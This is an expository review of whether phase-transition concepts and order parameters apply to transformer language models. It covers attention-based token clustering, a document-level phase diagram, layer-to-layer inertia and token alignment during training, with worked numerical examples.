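Hong and Hong (2025) give the example of water and vapour in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Heating water at normal pressure from 99 to 101 degrees Celsius lowers its density from about 960 kilograms per cubic metre to about 0.6. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity someone varies from outside. Density is the order parameter, and liquid and vapour are the phases.

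This transition is first-order because the density jumps. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero once the control parameter passes a sharp threshold. A crossover has no threshold, even if the change is fast. Hong and Hong, citing a review of the field, caution that "phase transition" is only a metaphor in deep learning because neural networks are far from thermal equilibrium.

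An average angle can be an order parameter. One example is the Kuramoto model, which Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues relate to attention in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023). Each of n oscillators has an angle θ_i and a natural speed ω_i, and turns towards the others with strength K:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/n) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

When K is small, the oscillators do not synchronise. Above a critical K, some of them do, and the average of cos(θ_i − θ_j) over all pairs rises above zero. This average meets four requirements for an order parameter:

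1. It separates phases, being close to zero without synchrony and positive with it.
2. It changes with a control parameter, K, and the change starts at a threshold.
3. It holds across system sizes. Without synchrony, chance gives an average of roughly ±0.1 for 10 oscillators and ±0.001 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the average settles at a fixed value as n grows.
4. It reflects interaction, since setting K to zero ends the synchrony. If an outside signal drove all the oscillators, their angles would agree even without any interaction, because of a common cause.

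Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derived order parameters for a small network with a single attention layer that learned to copy the previous token. The control parameter was the amount of training data. They described the attention pattern as a mixture of two patterns, attending equally to every token and attending only to the previous one, whose weights in the mixture are the order parameters.

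With softmax attention, the preferred mixture jumped towards copying at about 300 training sequences, which is a first-order transition. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function, the network went through a second-order transition to attending equally to every token, then a gradual crossover to copying. Both networks learned to copy, so the final behaviour does not show whether a network went through a sharp transition.

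A jump can also come from the way a quantity is calculated. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports jumps in an order parameter for next-token prediction. The jumps persisted when the token embeddings were frozen, so the paper attributes them to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, rather than to a change in geometry. With two possible tokens, as the difference between their scores rises steadily from −3 to 3, the probability of one token rises from 5% to 95%, and about half of that rise occurs in the middle third of the range.

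### The average angle between hidden states

The average angle between successive hidden states fails the size requirement. Liu and colleagues found that it falls roughly as 1/depth in Pythia's middle layers, so it would approach zero in a very deep network, whereas the density of water does not depend on how much water there is. Multiplying the angle by the number of layers removes most of the dependence on depth in Pythia, but the product is the total amount of turning, which cannot distinguish smooth dynamics from ensemble averaging.

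*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports three phases in the cosine between layers in GPT-2, which is 0.35–0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70–0.85 in the middle half and 0.60–0.70 in the last quarter. These phases are stages of one forward pass, not alternative states of a whole network, and the paper places their boundaries at the same fractions of depth in every model. With random embeddings, the cosine stayed above 0.92 at every layer. The paper concludes that training produces the three stages, but comparing two settings cannot show whether there is a threshold.

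Training time would be a better control parameter. Liu and colleagues measured only finished models, but Pythia's public checkpoints would allow measurements during training. Related evidence is not encouraging, since Gahtan and colleagues found that layers had similar states in both trained and untrained networks.

Nor does a small angle imply interaction, because the residual connection would keep successive states similar even if each layer ignored its input.

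### The average angle between weight updates

The angle between successive weight updates depends on several control parameters. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, larger batches made its cosine more negative, and momentum made it positive. But momentum makes the cosine positive even when gradients are unrelated, so the change of sign does not mark a new phase of training. Without momentum, the median cosine stayed slightly negative at all four learning rates, with no sign of a threshold.

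The cosine was negative in models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the sign holds across sizes, but the runs also differed in batch size and amount of data.

Interaction is the hardest requirement to meet. Even a single weight that fluctuates around its minimum and interacts with no others can show the same slightly negative cosine between updates that Chen and colleagues measured across millions of weights. Averaging over more layers does not help, because each layer could produce the same value on its own. Testing for interaction requires an intervention, as when Lee pushed one layer and measured the others.

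### A phase diagram of language models

The fullest attempt to find collective states in language models does not use angles between layers. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use two numbers to describe how the tokens of a document lie relative to each other and to other documents. They ran 96 long books, scientific papers and government reports through each model. At each layer, δ is the document's average hidden state minus the average over the other 95 documents. The covariance matrix C records how widely the document's own hidden states vary in each direction. The two numbers are

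u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The document distinguishability, u, is high if a document lies far from the others compared with its own spread. The document dimension, d_C, is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary.

Suppose the tokens vary in three perpendicular directions, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. Then tr C is 6 and tr C² is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so d_C is 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give a d_C of 3. If |δ|² is 9, u is 9/√18, or about 2.1.

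Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states cannot rise from one layer to the next in most networks. Common estimates of it nevertheless rise in early layers and fall later, which has misled some researchers into seeing a phase transition. The document dimension does not conflict with the proof because it measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and this evenness can increase from layer to layer.

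At each layer, a document is one point in a plot of u against d_C, and its points at successive layers form a path. Song and colleagues compared eight trained models from five families with 156 untrained runs. The untrained runs kept the trained models' architectures and token embeddings but had random layer weights, with scales from 0.005 to 1.

| Networks | Where most of the later layers lie |
|---|---|
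| 58 untrained runs, mostly with small random weights | "Collapse": high u and low d_C, so a document's tokens are nearly alike |
| 90 untrained runs, mostly with large random weights | "Noise": low u and high d_C, so documents are hard to tell apart |
| 8 untrained runs | The central region |
| 8 trained models | The central region, around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117 |

Song and colleagues call the central region the working phase and the area around it the drifting phase. The typical paths of the trained models entered the working phase about a tenth of the way through the network and stayed there. In their later layers, these models typically differed from their common centre by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.9 to 24 for groups of untrained runs whose random weights had the same type and scale.

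Part of this result follows from the definition of the phases. A point belongs to the working phase if trained models outweigh untrained runs among the 2,000 nearest points from later layers, so trained models must mostly end up in that phase. But the definition does not guarantee that eight models with different widths and training data would end up so close together or arrive so early.

The evidence on system size is limited. The trained models have between 28 and 48 layers but also differ in many other ways. The two phases overlap in a band, which Song and colleagues expect to narrow in deeper networks. A controlled test would vary only the depth.

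### The transition in Pythia-1.4B

Song and colleagues also used training time as a control parameter and measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Almost no later-layer states were in the working phase at step 256 of the 143,000-step run, but the vast majority were by step 512. The researchers interpret this as a phase transition.

The share of states inside a boundary can jump even when the states move smoothly, because each state counts as either inside or outside. Hong and Hong describe a similar objection to claims that language models gain abilities suddenly, which is that pass-or-fail scores can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Pythia also has no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so a jump between those steps would look the same as a steep rise.

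Before any training, 89% of the later-layer states were already in the working phase's region of the diagram. Song and colleagues still assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase because its path was only passing through that region, with an average cosine of 0.99 (an angle of 8 degrees) between successive displacements. Position in the diagram is therefore not enough to tell the phases apart, and u and d_C are not order parameters in the strict sense.

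### Whether one layer's displacement carries into the next

To distinguish paths that stay from paths that pass through, Song and colleagues modelled how they move. Let x_t be the position after layer t, using the logarithms of u and d_C, and let v_t = x_t − x_(t−1) be the displacement that layer t produces. Their equation is

v_(t+1) = α v_t + F(x_t) + η_t

Here F is the average displacement that depends only on position, and η is random variation. The inertia coefficient α measures how much of one layer's displacement carries into the next. It was 0.287 for the untrained runs and −0.001 for the trained models.

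Suppose two documents reach the same position in an untrained network, but the previous layer moved one of them 0.1 further to the right than the other. On average, the next layer will move that document about 0.029 further to the right than the other. In a trained model, the previous move makes almost no difference to the next one.

Near the centre of the working phase, the gap between neighbouring paths shrank by about 1.1% per layer in trained models and grew by about 2.2% per layer in untrained runs. Over 30 layers, the first rate would shrink a gap by 28% and the second would nearly double it.

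In Pythia-1.4B, the inertia coefficient α fell from about 0.54 to near zero between steps 256 and 512. This is better evidence of an abrupt change than the share of states in the working phase, because α is calculated without using the boundary between the phases. The rate at which paths converge became positive after the transition, but it did not jump.

Inertia resembles the angle between increments, since both concern whether a layer continues what the previous one did. But α describes the movement of two summary quantities rather than full vectors. For example, suppose each layer adds the same vector to every token in a document, and this vector is perpendicular to δ and to the vectors added by all earlier layers. Successive increments are then 90 degrees apart, but u rises at every layer, so the path through the diagram never reverses.

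Parallel increments can also produce a path that reverses. If δ starts at −1.2b and two layers each add b to all the document's tokens, the length of δ goes from 1.2 to 0.2 to 0.8 times the length of b, so u falls and then rises.

The inertia coefficient α also excludes movement that is predictable from position. If all paths at a given position drift the same way, the drift is included in F, and α can be zero even though successive displacements are parallel.

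A high α is not evidence that layers have learned to work together, because the untrained runs, whose layers contain independent random weights, have the higher value. Song and colleagues attribute inertia to properties of the hidden states that change slowly and are not captured by u and d_C. A document that keeps such a property for several layers may move in a similar way at each of them.

Their equation also assumes that layers have the same average effect on documents at the same position, so it cannot test whether layers specialise. It has one value of α for each group of networks, so a value near zero could come from a mix of places where displacements persist and places where they reverse.

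Song and colleagues call the boundary between the phases empirical and say its location may vary with the documents and models. They also leave open which quantities are the best coordinates. The later layers of the finished Pythia-1.4B lie around u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, some distance from the centre for the eight trained models. Song and colleagues caution against comparing Pythia's dynamics with those of the other models value by value, partly because the passages given to Pythia were much shorter.

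### Tokens that move together

The phase diagram describes a cloud of tokens, with the layers acting as steps in time. It therefore says more about the collective behaviour of tokens than about that of layers. After subtracting the average of the other documents, the average cosine between two tokens in the same document is approximately

E = u / (√d_C + u)

At u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, E is about 0.09, or an angle of 85 degrees. The hidden states of tokens in a trained model therefore have a small but definite tendency to point in the same direction. In five of the trained models, Song and colleagues found that a token's document was easier to identify from its hidden state in layers with a higher E.

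Attention gives tokens a way to influence each other. Geshkovski and colleagues model each token as a point x_i on a sphere, where it moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens:

dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j e^(β x_i·x_j) x_j / Σ_k e^(β x_i·x_k) )

P_i keeps only the part of the movement perpendicular to x_i, so the token's length stays at 1. A larger β gives more weight to tokens that already point in a similar direction. If the vectors have at least three entries, the tokens eventually merge into a single cluster for any β and almost any starting positions.

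The case β = 0 is simple enough to solve. If n tokens start at right angles to each other, the cosine between every pair is

(e^(2t) − 1) / (e^(2t) + n − 1)

With 32 tokens, the angle falls from 90 degrees to 80 at t = 1, 51 at t = 2 and 22 at t = 3.

Geshkovski and colleagues also plotted the probability that tokens had merged, for different values of β and time. The boundary between merged and separate tokens was sharper for vectors with more entries, as expected for a phase transition. But the tokens eventually form one cluster at every β, so the boundary marks when they merge, not whether they do. With large β, they can stay in several clusters for a long time before merging into one.

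The model has one attention head, no MLPs and the same simple weights in every layer. Reversing the sign of one weight matrix makes the tokens repel each other, so clustering depends on the weights, not just on attention. Geshkovski and colleagues observed clustering in ALBERT, a trained transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, but they show it for only one paragraph of text.

### Angles between tokens in trained models

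Tokens can also align because they have something in common. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts, which cannot interact because the model processes each prompt separately. The average cosine stayed around 0.2 across layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. An earlier study found that the cosine between tokens in the same prompt rises over the layers of Llama.

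The contrast suggests that layers do not simply push all hidden states in one direction. Schulte and Rügamer expect the rise within a prompt because the tokens update together and the same tokens affect them all. That explanation is also compatible with a common cause, since two tokens can both attend to a third without attending to each other.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Angles Don't Lie*, found that tokens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct aligned within each segment of the prompt (the system instructions, the worked examples and the question). In the last layers, tokens from different segments also aligned. As they trained the model on maths problems, both kinds of alignment increased overall, although alignment within the question fell at first.

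The average cosine for a question with q tokens includes each token's cosine with itself, so even 20 perpendicular tokens would score 1/20, or 0.05. Including these cosines slightly favours short questions. Tokens in the same segment also tend to share a subject, so the pattern alone cannot establish that they influence each other.

An intervention gives stronger evidence of collective behaviour. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss plateaued, then fell suddenly. During the plateau, the average cosine between hidden states at different output positions reached about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The hidden states then moved apart as the model learned where to attend.

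Gopalani and Hu multiplied attention to the correct positions by ten from the start, which limited the peak cosine to about 0.6, or 53 degrees, and sped up learning. When they weakened that attention, the tokens stayed aligned for longer. Starting with a fully trained attention layer limited the cosine to about 0.15, but starting with a trained MLP did not prevent the alignment. In this small model, the alignment depends on how tokens interact.

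Larger models showed similar alignment early in training. In OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. In four Pythia models, it rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. These measurements compared eight tokens that the model had just generated, and early Pythia models often repeated a single token, such as a line break. Repeated tokens start from the same vector, so their hidden states would be similar even without interaction.

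### Aligned tokens without aligned layers

Tokens can become more aligned with each other even when the layers' updates are not aligned. For example, tokens A and B start at right angles, and each of three layers adds the same vector of length 2 to both tokens, with each layer using a new perpendicular direction.

| After layer | Token A | Token B | Angle between the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 90 degrees |
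| 1 | (1, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0) | 37 degrees |
| 2 | (1, 0, 2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 2, 0) | 27 degrees |
| 3 | (1, 0, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 2, 2, 2) | 23 degrees |

Tokens can become steadily more aligned without interacting. This happens if each layer adds its own fixed vector to every token, whatever the input, even when the vectors from any two layers are exactly 90 degrees apart.

Layers can also align even when the tokens do not. If every layer adds (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to token A and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) to token B, each token's successive increments are parallel, but the two tokens stay at right angles.
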